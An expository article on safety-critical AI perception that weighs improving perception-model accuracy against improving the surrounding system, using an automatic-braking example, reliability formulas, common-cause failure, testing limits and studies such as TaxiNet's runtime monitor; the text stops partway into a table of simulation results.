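# System design versus model accuracy in safety-critical AI perception

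## The perception model and the system around it

Machine perception converts sensor data, from a camera, radar, laser scanner or medical imager, into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Engineers today mostly build it from neural networks trained on large sets of examples labelled by people. The trained component is the perception model. The system is the whole deployed product, which also includes the sensors, the software that tracks objects over time and plans a response, the monitors that check the model during operation, the fallbacks (such as slowing down or handing over to a person), the human operators, and the limits on where and how fast the product may run.

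Cars, trains, aircraft and clinics all use perception models, and a model that misses a pedestrian or a tumour can cause a death. Developers can make the model more accurate, so that its outputs agree more often with labelled test data. They can also accept that it will make errors and design the rest of the system so that those errors do little harm. Hardly anyone denies that both matter, but people disagree about where further work should go once a model is about as accurate as anyone can make it.

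### From camera image to brakes

This section uses an ordinary example, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the US road safety regulator has finalised a rule making automatic emergency braking standard on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The figures that follow are round numbers for illustration.

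A car is driving at 50 km/h, and its camera takes twenty images a second. One image shows a woman who has just stepped off the kerb 20 metres ahead. The model processes the image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1: "pedestrian, 0.62" around the woman and "pedestrian, 0.31" around a litter bin. The system discards the bin's box because its score is below the confidence threshold of 0.5. Tracking software links the woman's box to boxes from neighbouring images to estimate her speed and direction. It waits for three detections in a row so that the car does not brake for every brief false detection. A planning program projects her path and the car's, finds that they cross, and commands full braking. The brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second.

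At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, and its stopping distance (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration) is about 12 metres. That leaves 8 of the 20 metres to the pedestrian, or 0.57 seconds, for everything that must happen before braking starts, which is enough time for eleven images. At 30 km/h the stopping distance falls to 4.3 metres, leaving 1.9 seconds, or thirty-seven images. The same model therefore has more than three times as many chances to detect the pedestrian at the lower speed. These chances are not independent, because a single cause, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, may spoil all thirty-seven images.

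### Hits, misses and thresholds

To measure the model's accuracy, testers run it on images in which people have already drawn a box around every pedestrian. A reported box counts as a hit if it overlaps a labelled box closely enough; a common demand is that the shared area make up at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A labelled pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, and a reported box without a matching pedestrian is a false alarm. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are hits. Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the model finds. For a test set with 100 pedestrians, the count might look like this:

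| Confidence threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 97% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 30 | 76% | 95% |

Every row describes the same model. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 turns fifteen misses into hits and adds twenty false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. With only these three points, and zero contribution from the five pedestrians the model never finds, the area is roughly 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.89 + 0.15 × 0.76, or 0.87. Many benchmarks repeat this calculation with increasingly strict overlap requirements and average the results.

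A car on the road runs its perception model at a single detection threshold, which designers cannot choose from average precision. The right threshold depends on how the rest of the system responds to a detection. If every reported pedestrian triggers full braking in dense traffic, false alarms are themselves dangerous and the threshold has to stay high. If a doubtful report only makes the car ease off the accelerator, designers can lower the threshold to gain recall. Average precision also gives a child in the lane the same weight as a man on the far pavement. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), written largely at the car-parts maker DENSO, proposes separate targets for each combination of weather and time of day. In its example, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, but 85% of each on a fine night,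 because pedestrians are numerous and deserve priority by day.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the level beyond which developers cannot raise accuracy, or cannot show that they have raised it, at acceptable cost. Several things hold it down, and most of them lie outside the network. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, work through the case of a pedestrian and find seven sources of doubt:

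- what counts as a pedestrian at all (they include anyone in the road who is not inside a vehicle or riding something);
- whether the development data cover the relevant situations;
- how much the scene itself conceals;
- the range, resolution and placement of the sensors;
- disagreement and slips among the human labellers;
- what the model has actually learned;
- whether conditions in operation resemble those in training.

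A larger network or a better training procedure acts on the sixth item and leaves the others roughly where they were.

The most obvious limit is concealment. If a parked van hides the woman, she does not appear in the image and no model can detect her there. Fog, darkness and distance also remove information, to varying degrees. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee of engineers and computer scientists concluded that machine-learned perception will never be perfect and that system designers must plan for this.

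Wrong labels limit what a test can measure. If 10 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a flawless model scores 99.0%, because its answers differ from those ten labels. A model that scores 99.5% must have reproduced at least five of the mistakes. Scores above about 99% therefore mean little on such a test, and real datasets often have more than 1% wrong labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) reports that when several people rechecked every pedestrian in KITTI, a street-scene benchmark from 2012, they found at least 18% of the pedestrian labels missing or badly placed. Software for finding such errors overlooked up to 66% of them.

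A year later the group extended the work to four widely used datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). They raised the number of labelled objects in KITTI from 39,597 to 63,348, and the average precision of one detector, RT-DETR-L, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the fuller labels. This drop overstates the problem for a braking car, because many of the newly labelled objects are tiny and some lie in regions the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the missing ones amount to only 2.4% of the original labels. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of models as largely stable, and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, only closely ranked models swap places. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO, a detector that takes its object classes from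 text, climbs from fourth of six to first, so a team choosing a model from the old scores might have chosen differently with the new ones.

*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) defines the limit as the highest score that any model can reach when the test annotations contradict one another. On LVIS, one of the five datasets studied, the best models already scored at the upper end of the estimated interval for this limit. The paper concludes that models have enough capacity for current detection problems and that effort should go into cleaner data, especially test data. This finding concerns benchmark scores, and a model can reach the limit and still miss people in dark coats on the road if the test images contain few of them.

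Rare situations are hard to learn as well as hard to measure. Training usually minimises the average error, which is easiest to do by performing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. In a hypothetical test set of 950 pedestrians in daylight and 50 on rainy nights, a model that misses 5 of the first group and 15 of the second has an overall recall of 98%, but its recall on rainy nights is 70%. If winter makes half of all encounters rainy-night ones, overall recall drops to about 85% with no change in the model. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, as saying that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a person might be hit. Bloomfield and Rushby also point to evidence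 that rare cases have "fat tails", meaning that new kinds keep turning up however many the developers have already handled.

The same National Academies committee compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading 2019 model on the ImageNet photograph benchmark with the error rate of one in a billion that safety-critical engineering commonly expects. It concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet figure is per photograph, whereas aviation counts catastrophic failures per hour of flight. A camera that takes twenty images a second produces 72,000 an hour. At a 3% error rate, the model would misclassify more than 2,000 of them, nearly all without consequence. How many errors matter depends on the system around the model, so the model does not have to close the gap by itself.

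Finally, higher accuracy requires more data and better labels, which cost money. Developers can estimate how much data they need by plotting accuracy against the amount of training data and extrapolating. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, for example, cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the data. Better labels also take more labour. When Penquitt and colleagues asked eleven people whether a box held a pedestrian, the answers took about 38 seconds of labour per box and gave a 95% confidence interval 0.41 wide. Their most careful procedure averaged 48 answers and 125 seconds per box, and narrowed the interval to 0.24. The National Academies treat the accuracy target as a design choice, in which engineers weigh the cost of data against the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system.

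### Two kinds of uncertainty

Model uncertainty is the chance, as far as it can be known, that a given output is wrong. Part of it is epistemic, which means it comes from too little data and shrinks as more is added. If the training set contains few images of wheelchair users, adding more will help. The rest is aleatoric. It comes from sensor noise, label noise, and facts about the scene that the data do not contain, so it remains even when developers add more examples of the same kind. The National Academies suggest checking whether accuracy still rises as the training set grows. If it does, some of the remaining error is epistemic.

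Aleatoric uncertainty, usually called irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed camera in a fixed place. Finer sensors, more careful labelling and driving differently all reduce some of it. If the model cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee's advice is to slow down and move closer, and at night to turn up the headlights. These changes in the car's behaviour help with that object where more training data would not have. This is probably the best general reason to expect gains from improving the system when improving the model yields little more.

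A rule that slows the car when the perception model is unsure works only if the model's confidence is a reliable sign of its uncertainty. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that statements made with a confidence of 0.99 are true 99% of the time. A National Academies report lists calibration for complex outputs, such as the future paths of everyone at a crossing, as an open research problem. Results for current detectors on a related measure are not reassuring. Penquitt and colleagues compared the class probabilities of six detectors on COCO with the spread of answers from at least eleven annotators per object. Even where the detector had located the object correctly, the two distributions differed by about 25% to 75%, on a scale where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap.

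### The claim in three strengths

People who say system design matters more than accuracy may mean different things. R(m, s) denotes the rate of serious harm when model m runs inside system s.

The weak claim is that accuracy is not enough for safety, because R can still be too high however well m scores on test data. For example, a car with a flawless detector and worn brakes is unsafe. The chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in products, treats the claim as true by definition, since a model can cause harm only when a system acts on its output. Accidents also happen when every component works as specified but the system as a whole does not.

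The middle claim is that once m is near its ceiling, effort spent on s lowers R more than the same effort spent on m. Kuwajima and colleagues came close to this claim in 2019. They observed that improvement gets harder as accuracy nears 100%, and recommended safety analysis, rule-based safeguards around the model, and redundant components of differing design to handle the remaining uncertainty. But they wrote only that improving the model is "not the only means", not that it is the less effective one, and they did not measure how much either kind of effort reduces risk. The middle claim is the hardest of the three to test because it requires measuring both rates of improvement in the same units.

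The strong claim is that a less accurate model in a better system can be safer than a more accurate model in a worse one, so that R(m₁, s₁) is lower than R(m₂, s₂) even though m₁ scores lower on accuracy. A single well-measured pair where this holds would prove the claim, although it sounds bolder than the middle claim. That pair would not show that improving the system is generally a better use of effort than improving the model.

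The *Safety* chapter illustrates the strong claim with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure down, so a tank with thinner walls and a valve can be safer. As an analogy for perception, this overstates how much system design can help. The valve responds directly to pressure, independently of the walls, but a safety device for the braking car has to register the woman somehow, which is what the model failed to do.

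### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, prefer to make the surrounding system, rather than the AI model, responsible for safety. They reason that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so certifying the model would also require inspecting its internals or restricting it, and restriction removes some of the ability that made it attractive. In their example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings, while a separate layer with lidar or radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI makes errors, the safety layer steps in more often than passengers would like, which is a reliability problem and requires much less rigorous proof than a safety problem.

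Where no separate safety layer exists, Winther and Fredriksen let a monitor hand control from the AI to an older, proven controller. The monitor must switch before the state becomes unsafe, the old controller must be able to recover from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor may disable it. They concede that this depends on how quickly the situation can change. A chemical plant may leave minutes to act, whereas the braking car had 0.57 seconds. They also concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving, so designers can end up using it for safety functions after all.

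In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) turn the same slogan into advice for regulators. They say regulators should look at the deployed system in its setting, treat the model as an untrusted black box, and require external monitoring, diverse components and fail-safe mechanisms. They call better benchmark performance "welcome and necessary" but insufficient.

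Others would put the effort into improving the model. The *Safety* chapter complains that many projects in industry, government and universities discuss little beyond model robustness as their safety strategy. The case for this approach is stronger than that criticism suggests. A model that detects the woman removes the hazard at its source, and it can do so even in situations that no analyst thought to list. The National Academies insist on safeguards, but they also think developers must redesign machine-learned components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the system was built for.

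Added parts also bring faults of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour the system approach, write that runtime checks and the actions they trigger make a system more complex and may introduce new failures and hazards. An emergency brake that triggers too readily forces the main software to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set it off. Emergency braking also doesn't prevent every kind of collision; they cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. And a safety check that uses the same picture of the road as the planner offers no protection to a person missing from that picture.

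The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between them. In the case of the braking car, the camps differ on the practical question of whether anything outside the model can detect a pedestrian the model has missed. A guard without machine learning, such as a radar with simple rules, can be verified by conventional proof, but it brakes late and crudely, and carmakers disagree about whether to add lidar to cameras. A guard with its own neural network can react earlier and more gently, but someone then has to show that this network can be trusted too. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both, with the learned guard handling most problems so that the crude one seldom has to act.

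## What reliability theory says

Reliability theory is the mathematics of working out how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. For the braking car, it reduces the dispute over missed pedestrians to one line:

accident rate = rate of dangerous encounters × chance that the model misses throughout the useful braking time × chance that nothing else catches the miss

or R = e × p × q for short. Suppose someone steps into the car's path once in a hundred hours of driving (e = 0.01 per hour). The model fails to report the person in time in one such encounter out of 10,000 (p = 0.0001), and the rest of the system, perhaps a radar with simple rules, fails to catch one in ten of those misses (q = 0.1). R is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one collision in ten million hours.

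Bloomfield and Rushby give the US rate of fatal accidents as a little over ten per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles an hour. But matching human drivers may not be enough. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. They find it plausible that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

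Halving either p or q brings R down to 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the choice of which to work on depends on how much effort each halving takes. If the model's error rate falls with the square root of the amount of training data, each halving of p takes four times as much data, and three halvings take sixty-four times as much. A backup that still fails one time in ten probably still has easy improvements left, but one that failed one time in 10,000 would be as hard to improve as the model. The middle claim, that effort on the system achieves more once the model is near its ceiling, therefore depends on how hard it is to improve each part further. It is almost true by definition as long as the backup is far from its own ceiling.

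System designers can act on all three factors, whereas model developers act mainly on p. For example, driving more slowly gives the car more images to work with before it must brake, which lowers p without any change to the network. Keeping the car off streets with many pedestrians lowers e. These system changes are not necessarily cheaper than improving the model.

### When failures coincide

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if testers measure q among the encounters the model missed. They usually have the backup's failure rate over all encounters instead. The two rates are equal if the failures are independent, but they can differ greatly if a single circumstance makes both components fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

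The same problem affects p. Suppose the model misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and gets ten images of her as the car approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With one dangerous encounter per hundred hours, the car would go 10²² hours between such misses. If instead a dark coat causes the model to miss her either in all ten images or in none, the chance is 10⁻², and the car misses someone throughout the approach every 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous driving. The model has 99% recall per image in both cases. The value p = 0.0001 used above corresponds to a model with the same recall in which about one miss in a hundred lasts for the whole approach.

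The hypothetical figures below show how dependence affects q when encounters are divided into ordinary ones and hard ones, such as a dark coat against a dark wall. Hard encounters make up 1% of the total. The model misses 1% of them and none of the ordinary ones, so p is 0.0001 throughout, and e is 0.01 per hour as before.

| Backup | Fails in ordinary encounters | Fails in hard encounters | Fails on average | Accidents per hour |
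|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar that works well in the dark | 10.1% | 1% | 10% | 10⁻⁸ |
| Backup indifferent to the scene | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Second camera with the same weakness | 9.2% | 90% | 10% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same camera, perfected for ordinary scenes | 0% | 90% | 0.9% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first three backups have the same average failure rate, yet the accident rate varies ninetyfold. In the last row, the backup has become eleven times more reliable on average but prevents no additional accidents, because it improved only in scenes the model already handled. In general, the chance that the model and the backup both fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates across scenes. The covariance can be negative, as with the radar, so a designer can achieve a lower joint failure rate than independence would give.

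Engineers often summarise dependence as the share of failures that two components have in common. Two perception channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the channel has to act) will fail together once in 10⁸ demands if their failures are independent. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, they will fail together about once in 10⁶ demands (0.01 × 10⁻⁴), a hundred times as often. To return to roughly once in 10⁸, designers would have to reduce the shared part to about one in 10,000 of each channel's failures. Checking that they had succeeded would require observing at least 10,000 failures, and hence at least 10⁸ demands.

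Uncertainty about how many failures the channels share also matters. An engineer may be 90% sure that 1% of failures are shared but allow a 10% chance that the channels always fail together. The expected joint failure rate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the channels always fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence between diverse perception systems and no strong reason to believe in it, since some scenes are inherently hard to interpret. They have little doubt that diverse components generally do better than a single one, and they think testers can establish modest confidence in independence or detect signs that it is absent. Without any such evidence, the only guarantee is that two channels together fail no more often than the better one. In the example, that gives a bound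 of 10⁻⁴, and any claim of a further 10,000-fold reduction needs an argument about what causes the failures.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem if a guard is simple enough that it may contain no fault at all. They can then estimate the chance that it is faulty instead of how often it fails. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails every time the model does. If the model fails once in 10,000 demands and the guard has a 1% chance of containing a fault, their expected joint failure rate is at most one in a million, even if they find the same cases hard. This calculation still assumes that the guard's chance of being faulty is unrelated to how bad the model is, but that is easier to defend than assuming that their failures are independent from scene to scene. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such "possibly perfect" guards support very strong claims, and give the example of a conventional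 navigation system that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside permitted airspace. A pedestrian detector with a known miss rate cannot be such a guard, because its chance of being faultless is zero.

Nuclear power stations combine a guard of this sort with weaker layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. Nobody has to prove that the limitation system fails independently, because its purpose is to reduce the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

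### How much testing can show

Testing is a very slow way to get the formula's inputs when failures are rare. Suppose a tester starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another t hours is n/(n + t). It therefore has only a 1 in 2 chance of surviving another n hours, and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10n.

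Aviation regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life is about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of some 90 minutes each, which leads to a target of about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a test of 10⁹ hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. The braking car's 10⁻⁷ per hour is less extreme. A thousand test cars driving day and night would cover ten million hours in about fourteen months, but the evidence would still support only even odds. A million customers' cars, each driven an hour a day, would log 10⁹ hours in under three years, but only after the cars had been sold.

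Statistical testing is hard even for a modest target such as one failure in a thousand. Testers must draw cases at random from the conditions the system will operate in, reproduce those conditions faithfully, and judge every result correctly. For a perception system, they must know how often rainy nights and dark coats occur, as well as have enough pictures of them.

Engineers avoid 115,000 years of testing by combining test results with what they know about the design, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. They analyse the system to establish how confident they can be that it contains no faults, then make the most pessimistic assumption about how it behaves if it does contain one. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, if engineers have 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, then after n failure-free hours they can reasonably expect about 10n more.

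A simple version of the calculation behind the tenfold gain assumes a 95% chance that the system is faultless and a 5% chance that it has a constant failure rate, set to whichever value gives the worst prediction. After n hours without failure, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is then at least 96%. But it was at least 95% before testing began, because a faultless system never fails. If the prior confidence that the system is faultless is only 50%, the same test record supports just a 60% chance of another 10n hours without failure. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the analysis, and the result depends on how good the grounds are for believing that the analysis leaves a 5% chance of error rather than a 50% one.

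Engineers can examine a simple guard's rules and code for faults and claim some probability that there are none. They cannot do this for a neural network, because they do not understand its inner workings in enough detail and everyone expects it to make some errors. So the tenfold gain is available for conventional parts of the system but not, in this form, for the perception model. This is perhaps the clearest advantage of system design under reliability theory, but it concerns what engineers can demonstrate, which is not always what is safest.

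The multiplier also lets a manufacturer build up evidence in stages. If the first year of service amounts to 10⁵ hours, 10⁴ hours of testing may be enough to start, and that year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to this procedure when it relies solely on tests and accumulated experience, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. The first customers still bear more risk per hour than later ones. The procedure also assumes that the future resembles the past, so each software update or change of environment needs an argument that the earlier hours are still valid evidence.

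#### Measuring an improvement

Showing that a model has become slightly better can take more data than many benchmarks hold. Detecting a difference between 99.0% and 99.1% recall, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 150,000 independent labelled cases per model. KITTI originally had only 39,597 labelled objects of all kinds. Running both models on the same cases reduces the number needed to around 39,000 if the models disagree about only 0.5% of the pedestrians. The cases must still be independent, and thirty-seven consecutive images of one woman provide little more evidence than a single image.

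To detect a halving of the failure rate, a team needs to test each version on about 47/p cases, where p is the original rate. If a backup's failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, the exact formula gives about 430 cases per version. If a model's chance of a persistent miss falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, the number is about 470,000. A team can therefore find out within weeks whether a change to the backup works, but may never find out whether a change to the model did.

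The 430 cases must be ones that the model missed. With p at 0.0001, each takes about 10,000 dangerous encounters to collect, so all 430 take about 4.3 million. Splitting the accident rate into factors saves a lot of testing if the factors are independent, but verifying their independence uses up most of that saving. In practice, teams stage or simulate such scenes, or replay recorded misses to the backup. This is quicker, but the chosen misses may not be typical.

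### From confusion matrix to probability of failure

The formula treats an encounter as a single event. But the car senses, acts and moves repeatedly during an encounter, so an error may be harmless early on and fatal later. Several groups have worked out how to model that sequence starting from a confusion matrix, a table that most developers already produce. For each true class of object, it counts how often the model reported each possible class, including "nothing there".

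*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) applies the idea to a car approaching a crossing. The same researchers had set out the basic method in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). The road is a row of cells, and the car has a position and a speed. If a pedestrian is waiting, the car must stop in the last cell before the crossing; otherwise it must not stop at all.

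The analyst first divides each count in the matrix by the total for its true class, which gives the probability of each report given the true class. For each position and speed, the analyst then looks up what the controller would do on each report and adds the probabilities of the reports that lead to the same next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Software called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the total probability of all the paths that satisfy the requirement.

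Badithela and colleagues ran YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on front-camera images from 85 scenes of nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The detector had been trained on everyday photographs, not on nuScenes. It detected 31 of 152 labelled pedestrians within 10 metres, a recall of 20%. If a car had three independent chances to detect a pedestrian at that rate and needed one detection to stop, it would stop about half the time. In their full model, which also penalises stopping in the wrong place, the car met its requirements with a probability of around 20% at the lowest speed limit. The probability was lower at higher speeds because the car had less room to recover from a missed detection.

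The paper offers these numbers as an illustration, and they provide little evidence about any real car. The more useful result is how much the calculated probability of safe behaviour changed with the method of counting. A car that stops for one pedestrian also stops for five, so it doesn't need to detect all five. Counting images in which the detector found at least one pedestrian, instead of counting pedestrians, raised the probability. Using a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance roughly doubled it at low speeds. The detector was the same each time, so how much a given level of accuracy contributes to safety depends on the planner that uses it.

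The paper also varies the share of pedestrians detected in randomly generated matrices. The car almost always met its requirements once that share exceeded 99%. This design has no tracking and no backup, so meeting the requirements depends almost entirely on accuracy, as the accident formula predicts when q equals 1. Improving the model is more valuable when the system is poor.

The method's weak point is that it draws each report from the matrix independently of the previous image. If a dark coat hides the woman in every image, a car that needs only one detection is less safe than calculated. But a tracker that keeps her position through a brief gap in detection makes the car safer than calculated, and Badithela and colleagues expect that including tracking would make their estimates less pessimistic.

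### A taxiing aircraft with and without a monitor

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to compare one perception model in two systems. The model is TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller corrects the steering, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. The aircraft must not stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

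On 11,108 images from Boeing, the network's estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers sorted positions into five bands and headings into three. The counts for heading give these percentages:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
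| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network reports 70% of headings correctly overall, but it is wrong nearly half the time when the aircraft points right and almost never when it points left. A controller that relies on the network will therefore correct drift in one direction far better than in the other.

The second system adds a runtime monitor. The researchers extracted rules from the network that link patterns of internal activity to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and reads the camera again. After a fixed number of failures in a row, it hands control to a fallback such as the pilot. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the test images. The extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), reports accuracy on the accepted images of 65.78% for position, up from 62.39%, and 76% for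 heading, up from 69.99%.

The monitor lowered the calculated probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far. The network itself had not changed, so the gain came from system design. The monitor also raised accuracy on the images that the controller uses, and Păsăreanu and colleagues concluded that better network accuracy translates into better safety. Boeing responded by retraining the network. The result therefore supports both kinds of work, but it doesn't show which is the better choice, because nobody compared the cost of the monitor with the cost of retraining.

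The calculated chance that the monitor causes an abort is very small because the analysis treats each new camera reading as an independent draw with a 17.9% chance of failing the check. If the system aborted after eight failures in a row, for example, the chance of an abort starting from any given reading would be about 10⁻⁶. But if low sun is dazzling the camera, it will affect the next reading too. In the extreme case, where all eight readings pass or fail together, the chance of eight failures in a row is 17.9%. The aircraft would still be safe if the pilot took over promptly, but the system would be much less useful.

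Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to account for the limited number of images by computing confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. With intervals, the software could not get past four steps of movement in two hours, although without them it covered thirty steps in under a tenth of a second. They left transitions that never occurred in the data out of the interval calculation. The zero in the table reflects no errors in 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.14%. That may be negligible on a taxiway, but it is more than a million times the rate aviation accepts for catastrophic failures. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as average-case rather than worst-case, and say that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities.

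### Building in a margin for error

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses overconfident estimates. It studies a car braking for a stationary obstacle, with the distance to the obstacle divided into bins. For each bin, the usual method takes the share of images in which the detector found the obstacle and treats it as the true probability of detection. This ignores the error from limited sampling and the error from assigning one probability to a whole bin, even though detection improves as the car gets closer.

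Their method replaces the number with a range. It first computes a confidence interval for each bin, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with the desired confidence. It then fits a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and widens each interval by the amount the curve changes across that bin. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with. The model checker uses these ranges to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of avoiding a collision.

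The test used the CARLA driving simulator, the detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Five hundred runs at a steady 6 metres per second supplied 181,000 labelled detections. In another 500 runs, the braking system was active and the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. Cleaveland and colleagues' bounds contained the true value at every bin width they tried, while the estimates from the plain confusion-matrix method never did.

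Studies in this field rarely check a predicted failure probability against observed failures. This one did, and the plain method performed badly. That result should lower confidence in the exact figures of the earlier studies, though not necessarily in their comparisons. The new bounds can be very wide when the bins are wide, and their guarantee requires that the fitted curve never understates how much detection varies within a bin. This condition mostly held in the experiments, but the authors leave its theoretical justification to future work.

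The crash rate is so high partly because the system is so simple. The controller has no memory and brakes only when the detector finds something in the current image, so the braking cuts in and out when detection is intermittent. A few lines of tracking code might well prevent many of the crashes, although the study did not test this.

### Where the premises fail

All these calculations assume stable conditions. The TaxiNet analysis requires the mix of images to stay the same over time, and the braking study covers one obstacle in one simulator. On real roads, the mix changes with the season and the city. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for such changes with safety performance indicators, which are counts of minor violations that should be rare if the safety argument is sound. For example, a car might record each time it passes within a metre of a pedestrian. If one car does this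 too often, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, something in the design or the safety argument is wrong.

The encounter rate e is also uncertain because it depends on where and how people drive, and an error in e produces a proportional error in R. However, e cancels out when an engineer compares two designs on the same roads, unless one of the designs changes how the car drives, for instance by slowing down near parked vans.

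A wrong estimate of the dependence between the model's failures and the backup's distorts the comparison between improving the model and improving the backup, and can make either option look more useful than it is. Suppose that in a million dangerous encounters the model misses 100 people and the backup catches 90 of them, leaving ten collisions. Retraining then halves the model's misses to 50, but the backup would have caught all 50 of the people the model newly detects. The backup's failure rate among the remaining misses therefore doubles from 10% to 20%, and there are still ten collisions.

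## Benchmark and simulation studies: does a more accurate model drive more safely?

The calculations in the previous section start from assumed error rates. Researchers can also measure the link between accuracy and accidents directly, by putting perception models of differing accuracy into the same simulated car and counting the crashes. In this closed-loop test, the model's outputs steer the car, so an error changes what the sensors record next. Ordinary benchmarks are offline, or open-loop, which means the model processes recorded data and its outputs don't affect the next image.

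### Sixteen detectors in one car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, made the first such measurement for object detectors. They trained eight lidar detectors of different designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving sixteen models of varied quality. They ran each model in the same driving software in the CARLA simulator. A tracker passed on only objects it had followed for four frames in a row, a neural network called PlanT planned a path, and a controller turned the path into steering and throttle. The software received its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so its only perception task was to detect other road users.

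Each model drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in six towns. The researchers counted collisions and computed CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. They then correlated both results with several offline measures, using one data point per detector. The table gives absolute values, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

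| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
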